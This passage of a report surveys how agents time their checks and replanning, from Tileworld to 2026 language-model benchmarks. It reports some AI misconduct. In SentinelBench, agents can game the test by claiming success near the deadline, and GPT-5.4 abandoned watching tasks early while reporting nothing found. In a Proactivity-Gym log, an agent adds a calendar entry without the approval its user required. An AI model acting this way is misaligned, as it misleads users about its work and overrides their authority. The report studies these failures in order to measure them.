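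Scores on the same 233 events also vary greatly between evaluations. Without special training, Qwen3-8B scored 26.1 percent in the graph controller's evaluation and 73.3 percent in Fu and colleagues' evaluation, which used different instructions and a majority vote of three language models as the judge. That gap is nearly three times the controller's average gain. Comparisons are more trustworthy when the same judge scores both models. Fu and colleagues' model beat DeepSeek-R1 by about three points whether the judges were people or either of two groups of language models.

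Even a consistent judge could approve a good suggestion that interrupts the user at a bad time. Oh and colleagues found that language-model judges often fail to distinguish how well an agent does a task from whether its behaviour sustains the user's trust. The results support using a small graph model to rank events quickly, but whether it makes better decisions about real users' time is still untested.

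### Misses that leave no record

A filter's unnecessary calls to the large model are easier to detect than the items it wrongly drops. An unnecessary call leaves a run in the agent's log that found nothing to do. If the filter drops an item that needed action, the large model never examines it, and the log looks the same as if the filter had been right. An operator might see lower bills and no recorded errors while missed items pile up. Retraining the filter on its own log doesn't help, because the log has the correct answer only for items the filter let through.

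Learning theorists call this problem *apple tasting*, since the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to taste it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines a version in which a learner must answer yes or no about each item and sees the correct answer only after a "yes". In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner's record has a star in place of the answer after a "no".

It isn't possible to detect what a filter lost by examining only the later stages. Hou and colleagues describe this problem in systems that search for matching pairs of documents, where a first stage narrows down the candidates and may discard real matches. Someone tuning the later stages won't find the loss unless the tuning sample includes discarded pairs.

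### Auditing what the filter drops

The remedy is to send a random sample of dropped items to the large model anyway. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm of this kind, called "apple tasting", which Helmbold and colleagues published in 2000. It occasionally checks items that it predicts are bad.

Suppose the email filter drops 17,830 items in 100 days, and the assistant audits a random tenth of them, or 1,783. The audit finds three that needed action. Since each audited item stands for ten dropped ones, the filter probably missed about 30. If it let through 190 items that needed action, it caught about 86 percent of the 220 total, rather than the 95 percent its operator expected. At $20 each, the misses cost about $6 a day instead of the expected $2.

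However, three misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 88 missed items, so the filter may have caught anywhere from 68 to 97 percent. The audit costs $1.78 a day. After subtracting the value of the misses it recovers, it would raise the filter's expected daily cost from $4.19 to about $5.77.

Auditing can be more efficient when it focuses on items that the filter nearly let through. The assistant might audit half of the highest-scoring dropped items and 5 percent of the rest, then count each miss in the first group as two and each miss in the second as twenty. One system in Hou and colleagues' comparison chooses calibration documents similarly, favouring high scores but including a uniform random sample. The random sample matters because an overconfident filter can give a very low score to an item that needs action.

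Audits have to continue as long as the filter runs, because the mix of mail may change. Hou and colleagues point out that a change in the filter's scores can be seen without calling the large model, so it can serve as a warning that the thresholds need recalibrating. Audits also find only the misses that the large model detects.

Audits are least practical where misses do the most harm. If an audit of *N* dropped items finds no misses, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate among dropped items is below about 3/*N*. When a miss costs $20, showing that the rate is below the 0.5 percent limit means auditing 600 items without finding a miss, which costs $60. When a miss costs $200, the limit falls to 0.05 percent, and the audit requires 6,000 items, more than a month of everything the filter drops, and costs $600. For the most serious items, an operator can instead write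 rules that bypass the filter. Fu and colleagues recommend such hard constraints so that a cost-based threshold never suppresses a critical security warning.

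## When should an agent reconsider a plan it is already carrying out?

An agent's plan can become outdated while the agent is carrying it out. For example, an email assistant that is arranging a refund might receive a message cancelling the request. The assistant could reconsider its plan before every step, but at most steps it would have no reason to change the plan, and each reconsideration takes time and tokens.

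### How a plan saves computation

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) explains why an agent with limited computing power benefits from committing to plans. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting doesn't have to keep weighing everything else she could do with the afternoon. She only has to work out how to get there, and she can ignore any option that would make her late. She can also leave details open, such as which route to take, because circumstances may change before she needs to decide.

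In one design for an artificial agent, a *compatibility filter* compares each new option with the agent's current plans. The agent deliberates about options that fit its plans and normally ignores those that conflict with them. A simple filter might reject any option that overlaps in time with something the agent already intends to do.

An agent that always ignored options that conflict with its plan would carry on with plans that no longer made sense. The design therefore includes a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which the agent weighs a conflicting option against its plan. Like the email filter, the override has to use much less computation than the reasoning it triggers, or the agent might as well weigh every conflicting option.

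### Useful and wasted reconsideration

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders its plan because of a conflicting option, and *bold* when it doesn't. Either can be a mistake, as they show with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty screen, assumes the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a new one.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
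|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes, and turns it up | Worthwhile: it saves a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes, and repairs it | Wasteful: repair is slightly better, but deciding took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes, and replaces it as planned | Wasteful: nothing changes |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Right: it would have kept its plan anyway |
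| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Mistaken: it misses a worthwhile change |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing the two would delay important work | No | Right: the comparison would cost more than it gained |

When Rosie repairs the old tube, it makes a slightly better choice than it had planned but is still worse off, because it could have replaced the tube and started its next job sooner.

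No override can avoid all such mistakes. If an override could reopen the question only when a change was worthwhile, the agent could skip the deliberation and switch. A designer can only choose which mistakes the agent makes more often. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there may be a way to save one, even though some of that deliberation will be wasted. If one replacement tube is about as good as another, Rosie should use the one it brought.

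Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could adjust its override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. But missed opportunities usually don't appear in the agent's log, so an agent that learned only from its log would tend to reconsider its plans too rarely.

If an agent gets no signal when its plan goes wrong, it can use the square-root formula for polling to set a rough schedule for reconsidering the plan. Suppose a plan fails at random about once every 12 hours, the agent wastes $6 an hour after a failure until it notices, and reconsidering costs $0.50. The agent should then reconsider about every 85 minutes.

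### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a simulated world for testing when agents should reconsider their plans. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear at random. In their version of the override, the robot reconsidered its target when a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set margin.

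In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare fixed policies. A cautious agent reconsidered at every step, a bold agent reconsidered only after finishing its current plan, and agents in between reconsidered after a set number of steps. The philosopher Cariani writes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, and cautious agents did better when it changed very fast.

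Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), ran similar experiments on a grid 20 squares wide, where the agent only had to reach a hole to score. They varied the *dynamism*, which is the speed of the world relative to the agent, from 1 to 80, and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 time steps. They measured *effectiveness* as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score.

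Even when planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slowly changing worlds. The cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28, where an average hole would last about 21 of the agent's moves. Longer planning times hurt the cautious agent most, because it stopped to replan after every move.

### Reconsidering only on relevant events

An agent that reconsiders every few steps does so regardless of what has happened. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered only on specified events, such as the disappearance of the target hole. Such an agent stops walking towards a hole once it disappears, and it doesn't make a new plan after every change elsewhere on the grid.

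*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares triggers for replanning in a language-model agent that works with a partner. The agent estimates what the partner is doing and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts that estimate. In one setting, the agent earned about as much as agents with other triggers but replanned far less often.

| When the agent replans | Replans per episode | Average reward |
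|---|---|---|
| The partner's behaviour contradicts its estimate | 2 | 1,533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| The partner finishes a task or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
| A separate language model recommends it | 119 | 1,480 |

Other triggers earned more in some other settings, but none did so consistently. The number of replans also excludes the computation each trigger uses, which is considerable when a language model makes the recommendation.

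### Estimating whether reconsideration is worthwhile

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that applies Russell and Wefald's value-of-computation test. Before each move, the agent uses the test to choose between taking the next step of its plan and deliberating. Calculating the value of deliberation exactly would take too long, so the Tileworld agent uses an estimate. It keeps to its plan as long as

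distance to its target < average distance to all squares / number of new holes

The number of new holes is an estimate of how many have appeared since the agent last deliberated, based on how fast the world changes. The right-hand side is a rough guess at how close the nearest new hole is. If the average distance is seven squares and the target is three squares away, the agent carries on after one or two new holes and reconsiders after three.

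When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness fell to about the same level as the bold agent's, but it made far fewer moves than the bold agent.

The adaptive agent reconsidered more readily when planning took longer, although under the square-root formula it should reconsider less readily. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is making a long plan. The result may also be partly because their estimate counts holes that appear during planning but subtracts nothing for the planning time.

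Cariani objects that the estimate ignores how much the holes are worth and where the new ones are, and doubts that comparing two features of a grid counts as reasoning about reasoning. Cariani proposes a simpler rule, that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is good enough on some feature that takes almost no computation to assess. For example, an agent on its way to a distant hole might reconsider whenever a new hole appears right beside it, without first working out the full value of switching. The rule applies to many tasks, but a designer still has to decide which features count and how good an option must be on them.

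### Teaching a language model when to plan

A language-model agent can write a new plan before each action or keep following its current one. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, compared planning frequencies in Crafter, a Minecraft-style game where the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without further training, and trained an 8-billion-parameter one to choose when to plan.

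| Model | When it plans | Reward | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70 billion, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70 billion, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion, practice only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8 billion, practice only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8 billion, examples and practice | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
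| 8 billion, examples and practice | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The large model did worse when it planned at every step than when it planned every four steps, despite writing more than three times as many tokens. The game pauses while the model thinks, so lost time can't explain the difference. Paglieri and colleagues attribute it largely to instability, since an agent that keeps making new, imperfect plans keeps changing direction. They found some support in a second task, where the model navigated a network while seeing only the part nearby. It doubled back most often when it planned at every step, though it also doubled back often when it never planned.

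The best planning frequency depends on the model as well as the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did best in the network task when it made no plan or planned only once, at the start.

Models told to "plan only when necessary" tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore first trained the small model to imitate 1,024 games in which the large model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without the example games planned a great deal and played worse than one that never planned.

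After both stages of training, the small model wrote 85 percent fewer tokens than the large model at its best. Its reward was also 0.008 higher, but that difference is too small to mean much. The better evidence that planning helped is that the small model scored 0.387, while a model that went through the same stages without plans scored 0.298.

The trained model still abandoned many plans for no clear reason. Another language model judged that the trained model completed 20 percent of its plans within 15 steps, replaced 41 percent with good reason, and did neither with the remaining 39 percent. In a separate test, penalizing the model for each planning token made it plan less often and more briefly, with little effect on its score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model may no longer need to write out its plans.

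### Choosing where and when to think

An agent that postpones planning may be able to plan later with better information or less computation. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained a controller to take advantage of this. At each step, the controller decides whether a planning program should keep improving its plan or the agent should act on the best plan so far.

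They tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle can head for either of two finish lines, but an obstacle may block the nearer one, and the vehicle finds out only when it gets there. Planning a detailed route to the farther line is wasted effort if the nearer one is clear. In the other task, a robot crosses a radioactive area and absorbs radiation both while planning and while moving, so it should plan where radiation is low.

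Budd and colleagues trained the controller on 10,000 problems from each task and then tested it on 1,000 new ones. They measured *excess cost*, which is the combined cost of planning and acting minus the cost of carrying out a perfect plan found without any computation. The table gives each method's excess cost as a multiple of the learned controller's.

| Method | Obstacle task | Radiation task |
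|---|---|---|
| Learned controller that can plan at any point | 1 | 1 |
| Controller that considers only the next planning step | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| Learned controller that can plan only at the start | 1.30 | 2.9 |
| Best fixed ratio of planning to acting | 1.51 | Similar to planning only at the start |

The controller that considers only the next planning step accounts for the radiation where the robot is, but not for the chance to plan somewhere safer later. Here too, a one-step estimate of the value of computation is inadequate. In one run, the learned controller planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation and planned for longer there. It then planned only once more on an 80-step route.

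The controller can't send the robot somewhere just to plan, because the planning program chooses the route. The controller also needs many practice problems similar to the real ones, and the planning program needs an accurate model of the robot's surroundings. An email assistant has no such model of what its correspondents will do.

### How far the old and new results agree

The Tileworld and Crafter experiments both show that reconsidering at every step can do harm even when thinking takes no time. The causes may differ. The Tileworld program always found the nearest hole and the fastest route to it, but a language model's plans contain mistakes, and every new plan is another chance to make one. If mistakes are the main cause, frequent planning should do less harm to better models. Paglieri and colleagues used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the interval that worked best in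 their experiments, four steps, is unlikely to be the best for current agents.

Budd and colleagues add to the evidence from Tileworld's adaptive agent that adapting to the situation works better than reconsidering on a fixed schedule. The sizes of the gains aren't comparable, because effectiveness, reward and excess cost are different measures.

The Tileworld finding that agents should reconsider more often when the world changes faster remains largely untested for language models. Crafter waits for the model to finish thinking, and Paglieri and colleagues didn't vary how fast Crafter changes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that training for reasoning usually assumes the world stands still while the model thinks, which suits coding but not tasks where events continue. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduces tests where events continue during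 reasoning. On these tests, an agent that combined quick reactions with longer planning did better than agents limited to one or the other as the tasks became harder and time shorter.

Replanning can also take more computation as a run goes on, whereas each Tileworld experiment kept the amount fixed. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a request for a new plan typically includes recent observations, actions and failures, and that replanning slows down as this record grows. By the square-root formula, if each reconsideration comes to take four times as much computation over a long run, the agent should wait twice as long between them, unless it can shorten the record first.

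## How well do current language-model agents time their checks?

In tests published in 2026, language-model agents timed their checks poorly. Agents with nothing to do but wait checked far too often, while those busy with other work hardly checked at all.

### Waiting for a web page to change

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks that consist largely of waiting. Its ten imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a share-trading site, each play back a ten-minute script of events while the agent watches. In one task, the agent must tell the user when a share price reaches $520. In another, it must apply for any new job that mentions a particular piece of software.

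In 38 of the tasks, the agent only has to watch and report. In another 42, it has to do something on the site, such as opening conversations to look for an attachment. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when time runs out. These 20 tasks penalise agents that report success just before the end whether or not anything has happened, a strategy that would otherwise work.

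The agents saw screenshots and could click, type and scroll. One version had a sleep tool, which paused it for as many seconds as the model chose. The other had a wait_for tool, which took a condition in ordinary language and a time limit, such as "a new email to arrive" and 300 seconds.

The wait_for tool uses two-stage filtering. It saves the page's text when the wait begins and compares the current text with the saved version every second. If it finds changes it hasn't already examined, it calls the language model to check whether they meet the condition, and the agent resumes work if they do. Each time the condition isn't met, the tool waits longer before calling the model again, up to a minute, so that a busy page doesn't trigger too many calls. It also reloads the page from time to time in case the page doesn't update itself. When the time limit expires, it reloads once more and has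 the model check all the changes together.

The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested. Maldaner and colleagues also slowed the scripts down so that tasks took up to 40 minutes.

| GPT-5.4 | wait_for, 10 minutes | Sleep, 10 minutes | wait_for, 40 minutes | Sleep, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 100 | 75 | 68 | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
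| Median reaction time | 51.7 seconds | 42.3 seconds | 54.8 seconds | 38.9 seconds |

The sleep tool was expensive because the models typically slept for only 5 or 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per ten-minute task with the sleep tool and 6 with wait_for. In the longer tasks, the cost of success with the sleep tool rose steadily as the wait got longer, and one task cost $31.15.

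All this checking with the sleep tool made GPT-5.4 react about 16 seconds sooner in the 40-minute tasks, for an extra $4.17. If we take the medians at face value, that would be worth paying only if delay cost more than about $940 an hour. The two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, cost about twice as much with the sleep tool and took about twice as long to react.

### Giving up early

GPT-5.4 also tended to stop watching too soon when it had the sleep tool. It sometimes ended a task by reporting that it had found nothing, although the user had asked it to keep looking. This caused most of its failures in the 40-minute tasks. In the ten-minute tasks where the event never happened, it failed 6 of 20 with the sleep tool and 1 of 20 with wait_for.

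A likely reason is that the sleep tool returns control to the model after every pause, which gives the model another chance to stop early. With wait_for, an ordinary program does the waiting, and the model answers only a narrow question about what has changed. But agents with wait_for were slightly more likely to miss an event and keep waiting until time ran out.

### When looking requires clicking

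The models completed more of the tasks that required action when they had the sleep tool than when they had wait_for. GPT-5.4 completed 60 percent with sleep and 50 percent with wait_for. That is a difference of only four tasks, but Qwen also did better with sleep (36 against 24 percent), as did GPT-4o (14 against 12 percent).

This is probably because wait_for watches the text of one open page, and in many of these tasks the relevant text is elsewhere. If attachments are visible only inside a conversation, a new one may change little or nothing on the page that lists the conversations. An agent that wakes from sleep can open each conversation and look. A developer could give an agent both tools, so that it uses wait_for when the change will be visible on the open page and regular checks when it has to look on other pages.

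GPT-5.4's overall lead of seven tasks with wait_for is the net result of completing six more of the tasks that needed only watching, five more of those where nothing happened, and four fewer of those that required action. With 100 tasks per version, a lead of seven could be due to chance, but the fivefold difference in cost is much harder to attribute to chance.

The events in SentinelBench are also unusually easy to catch, because most conditions stay true once they have been met, so an agent that looks late still succeeds. Maldaner and colleagues point out that a brief event, such as a share price that dips and recovers, would be a harder test. The benchmark's events are equally likely at any moment in the ten minutes, so an agent can't do better by learning when events usually happen.

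### Remembering to look while doing something else

An agent busy with other work has to remember that there is something to look for. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment *prospective memory*. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) separates three states that an agent can confuse: whether an intention is still pending, whether it is ready to act on, and whether the agent then carries it out.

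*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people play through an imaginary week. At each of 80 steps, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday activities. It also sees a list of tasks mixed with decoys and should select only the tasks due at that moment. The agent has 81 tasks to complete over the week, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some instructions change or lapse during the week.

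The scenes don't show the clock, the email or nine other sources, such as a bank balance or the progress of a delivery. The agent has to query a source to see it. Fifteen tasks depend on a hidden source other than the clock.

Liu and Gabriel tried eight models in eight setups:

- The baseline is a single model with no extra help.
- With the to-do ledger, the model keeps a short list of what it intends to do and rewrites it at every step.
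- With the optional heartbeat, the model can switch on a reminder every 30 or 60 simulated minutes.
- Two forced heartbeats switch the reminder on automatically, at 30 or 60 minutes.
- In the team, three specialist models suggest queries and tasks, and a coordinator decides what to do.
- Two voting setups replay the team's evidence and let the specialists decide by majority or unanimously.

The table leaves out the unanimous vote, which had the lowest F1. The F1 scores are averages over the eight models, and the false alarms are totals.

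| Setup | Average F1 | False alarms | Caught, if the clock was needed | Caught, if another hidden source was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.0% | 199 | 46% | 3% |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 | 45% | 2% |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 | 55% | 10% |
| Forced, every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 55% | 11% |
| Forced, every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 60% | 16% |
| Team with coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 60% | 5% |
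| Team, majority vote | 37.2% | 655 | 68% | 17% |

In the baseline, the models made 106 queries in total, about 13 each over a simulated week. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task that depended on a library notice because it never queried the library's channel.

Looking more often was not enough to fix this. The team made about 208 queries per model but caught only 5 percent of the tasks that depended on a hidden source other than the clock, and only 45 percent of those that were evident from the scene itself. It gathered far more information but was worse at choosing what to do with it.

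### Why forced heartbeats also raised false alarms

A heartbeat in PM-Bench is a reminder that lists sources worth checking but not whether anything is due. It makes models query more, so they find more of the due tasks. But heartbeats also arrive when nothing is due, and some models responded by acting as well as checking. Liu and Gabriel observe the same trade-off across their setups, where the methods that catch more tasks often do so by acting more readily. Their instructions may have encouraged this by allowing the model to act even if unsure.

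The published scores allow rough estimates of how each heartbeat changed the number of correct actions and false alarms. Compared with the baseline, the forced 30-minute heartbeat added about 36 correct actions and 290 false alarms across the eight models. With the values from the inbox example, the added correct actions would gain about $700 and the added false alarms would lose $14,500. The optional heartbeat added about 40 correct actions and reduced false alarms by 21.

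The forced 30-minute heartbeat affected overall scores differently across models. It raised GPT-5.4's F1 slightly, from 72.5 to 74.1 percent, but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 43.1 to 30.3 percent. Qwen3-14B accounts for most of the fall in the average, which would have been only 0.7 points without it.

### What the 65.1 percent refers to

The abstract of PM-Bench gives 65.1 percent as the score of the best agent, GPT-5.4. In the paper's results, however, 65.1 percent is the average over all eight models with the optional heartbeat, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 percent in that setup.

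The optional heartbeat's lead also depends heavily on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0 percent in the baseline to 71.9 percent with the optional heartbeat. Two larger models of the same family reached only about 50 percent. Without Qwen3-8B, the heartbeat's advantage over the baseline shrinks from 5.1 points to about 1.5, and the to-do ledger comes first with 65.0 percent against 64.1.

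All the runs used the same simulated week, and a different week could easily change the order of setups that are only a few points apart. The low rate of queries and the poor results on hidden sources are better supported, since they appear in every single-model setup.

### Deciding what can wait

An agent with two things to do may have to postpone one and come back to it. Oh and colleagues tested this in Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten simulated scenarios that each last 7 to 10 days. They combined nine models with three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and schedules its work. The harnesses were OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Not every model ran in every harness, so there were 23 combinations, each run 90 times.

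The test scores the quality of the agent's work, how it divides its time, and whether it takes as much initiative as the user wants. It also has two other language models rate how much a user would trust the agent.

The score on dividing time is based on one moment in each scenario when two tasks compete. In one scenario, a shopper is free to talk on the phone for 20 minutes. Reviewing an order takes 10 minutes and discussing a warranty takes 20, so there isn't time for both. Orders close at noon, but the shopper can add the warranty any time in the next 30 days. The agent gets credit only if it starts reviewing the order now and explicitly postpones the warranty discussion.

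| Model and harness | Quality of work, out of 100 | Chose the urgent task | Deferred the other | Did both | Took the right amount of initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 84% | 65% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 73% | 44% | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 74% | 27% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 52% | 10% | 10% | 51% |
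| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 58% | 7% | 7% | 47% |
| Average of all 23 | – | 44% | 11% | – | – |

Agents chose the urgent task about four times as often as they deferred the other one. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because an agent that did the urgent task and intended to return to the other would fail if it didn't say so. However, few agents seem to have intended to return. When Oh and colleagues separately rated plans for the postponed task, Opus 5 averaged 51 out of 100 and no other model averaged more than 16.

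The size of the gap also depends on the judge. One of the two judging models judged that agents chose the urgent task in 31 percent of runs, and the other in 57 percent. Deferral was rare by both models' figures, at 13 and 9 percent respectively.

Oh and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off for these runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at its highest reasoning setting, the score for doing both rose from 10 to 17 percent. The model did better at a medium setting than at the highest, so too little reasoning doesn't seem to be its main problem.

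The agents also often failed to act even when the user had told them to go ahead without asking. In these tasks, 77 percent of cases ended without a valid attempt to act, compared with 46 percent for Opus 5. The models in PM-Bench, by contrast, often acted when nothing was due, which suggests that an agent's readiness to act depends heavily on its setting and instructions.

### How people judged the timing

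The 30 participants in the accompanying study read logs of an agent's behaviour and imagined being its user. They accepted correct help that competed with the user's own work in only 27 percent of responses, but accepted flawed help prepared overnight in 98 percent. They expected to spend about 20 minutes correcting the flawed help.

The first figure is low partly because the immediate help did real damage. In one scenario, the user has ten points of AI allowance left and needs eight for a job application due that evening, but help with a different document would use six. A second comparison is more informative because it removed such conflicts. The immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and threatened no deadline, yet 64 percent of responses still preferred to have the work done overnight. One participant who preferred immediate help explained that users can't correct an agent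 midway while they are asleep.

Oh and colleagues also measured trust on a five-point scale over a simulated week. In one log, the user has asked to approve every calendar entry, but the agent adds one without asking, though the entry is correct and conflicts with nothing. Across the logs, trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent went from the user's preferred level of initiative to the wrong one, and rose by 1.27 points after the opposite change. In a log where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although participants rated the last action itself at 4.71.

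People minded unauthorised action more than needless questions. When the user required approval, 68 percent of choices favoured an agent that asked first but did incomplete work over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated everything, 85 percent favoured an agent that asked unnecessarily but did complete work over one that did incomplete work without asking. This fits the assumption in Horvitz's LookOut that a needless question does less harm than a needless action.

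The participants were students and professionals who used language models at least four days a week, so people with less experience might react differently.

### Training a model to act earlier

Developers can also train a model to improve its timing. Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProActor*, did this for an agent that follows a conversation between a customer and an adviser and proposes software actions, such as updating an account. Often any turn within a range is an equally good time to propose an action, so training the model to copy one turn would penalise the others.

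Ding and colleagues first had a language model read each conversation to the end and mark the turns at which each action would have been appropriate. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, with reinforcement learning. At each turn the model proposed several sets of actions, and training made the highest-scoring sets more likely. One version of the reward was another language model's rating of the timing. A mixed version combined that rating with how well the proposals matched the marked actions.

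They tested the models on customer-support conversations and mortgage consultations. In the table, "in time" is the share of proposed actions that came no later than the marked turns. A false trigger is an unmarked action that the model declared ready.

| Model | Support: in time | Support: false triggers | Mortgages: in time | Mortgages: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProActor, timing reward | 23.5% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 3.6% |
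| ProActor, mixed reward | 25.2% | 10.9% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 21.4% | 4.8% | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 17.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 0.01% |

The trained models triggered earlier but also produced more false triggers. On the support conversations, the timing reward raised the share of actions proposed in time by 57 percent from its level before training, but it also raised the rate of false triggers to about 3.5 times its earlier level. Both measures rose faster when timing had more weight in the mixed reward, so the weight works much like a filter's threshold.

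Ding and colleagues use a single index that combines timing with the accuracy of the proposals. The two trained models ranked first and second on the support conversations but only fourth and seventh on the mortgage consultations, where Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first. That is a good result for a small model that runs on modest hardware, but it doesn't show that training for timing works better than using a stronger model. The test also covers only the decision to act, because the agent reads every turn instead of choosing when to look.

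### Effects of the model and effects of the tools

A low score can come from the model, its tools or the instructions around it. SentinelBench can partly separate these causes because it varies the model and the tool independently. The number of completed tasks depended mostly on the model. With wait_for, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 raised it from 48 to 75. When wait_for replaced the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 completed seven more tasks, GPT-4o two more and Qwen one fewer, but the cost fell by between half and four fifths.

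In Proactivity-Gym, the strongest models' results also depended on the harness. Opus 5 handled both competing tasks correctly in 62 percent of runs in OpenClaw and 41 percent in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 26 percent of runs in OpenClaw and 10 percent in Codex. The small open models stayed below 8 percent in every harness, so a better harness seems to help only a model that can already detect the conflict.

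*HiMe* (2026) describes a health-monitoring agent in which a language model turns a user's request into a simple statistical condition. A program then tests readings from a wearable device against that condition and calls the model when they meet it. The system's developers compared this with running the same analysis on a fixed schedule, using 47 artificial anomalies for each of four models. The condition cut token use by a factor of 49 to 121. The two smallest models caught more anomalies with it, and Qwen3-8B rose from 69 to 89 percent. The two larger models caught somewhat fewer, and one fell from 57 to 43 percent. The comparison counts only cases in which the condition was met, so it may overstate the condition's benefits.

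A tool's description can change when an agent checks. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the description given to a model for a tool that schedules its own next wake-up. The description forbids short sleeps to poll for background work that the harness already tracks, and tells the model to think about what it is actually waiting for. In one case it recommends two sleeps of about 270 seconds each, just under the five-minute lifetime of Anthropic's default cache. An agent that follows this advice may appear to have good judgement about timing when much of it came from the developer.

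Many standard tests can't detect bad timing. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* notes that OSWorld, a common test of computer-use agents, is largely static, so an agent can wait a long time after every action without lowering its success rate. The paper therefore adds 49 web tasks in which the page changes while the agent is acting. To isolate the effect of the tool the agent uses to perceive the screen, it varies only that tool and keeps the agent, its instructions and its permitted actions the same.

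### Newer models and the length of a wait

Every model in these tests now has a successor, including the strongest, Opus 5, which was followed by Opus 5.5. The scores for deferring work and querying hidden sources are therefore probably out of date, especially since larger models did better within every family in Proactivity-Gym. The savings from wait_for should last longer, because a program that compares two pieces of text will still use much less computation than a call to a large model.

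*AgentTime* (October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on a related skill, predicting how long their own work would take. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of how complex the task was. Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes, and its running time varied more with the task. Both models tended to overestimate how long tasks would take. Giving them more information beforehand didn't reliably improve the predictions, and it led GPT-5.6 Sol to predict longer times.

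An agent that overestimates how long a job will take will sleep past the end of it. Even if it sleeps for only half the estimated time, it will wake late when the estimate is more than twice the true time. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises against using Claude Code's repeating tasks for anything that needs exact timing, or for medical and security monitoring, payments or trading.

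## What stops the checking from going on forever?

An agent might go on computing forever for two reasons. It might never finish deciding whether to check, because making that decision takes computation, and so does working out whether the decision is worth computing. Or it might finish its task and keep verifying the result, because it can never be completely sure it succeeded.

### Deciding how to decide

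The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that, under standard decision theory, someone betting on a distant digit of π would have to compute that digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Weighing that cost against the prize might avoid the waste, but the person then has to work out how much thinking is worthwhile, which also takes thought.

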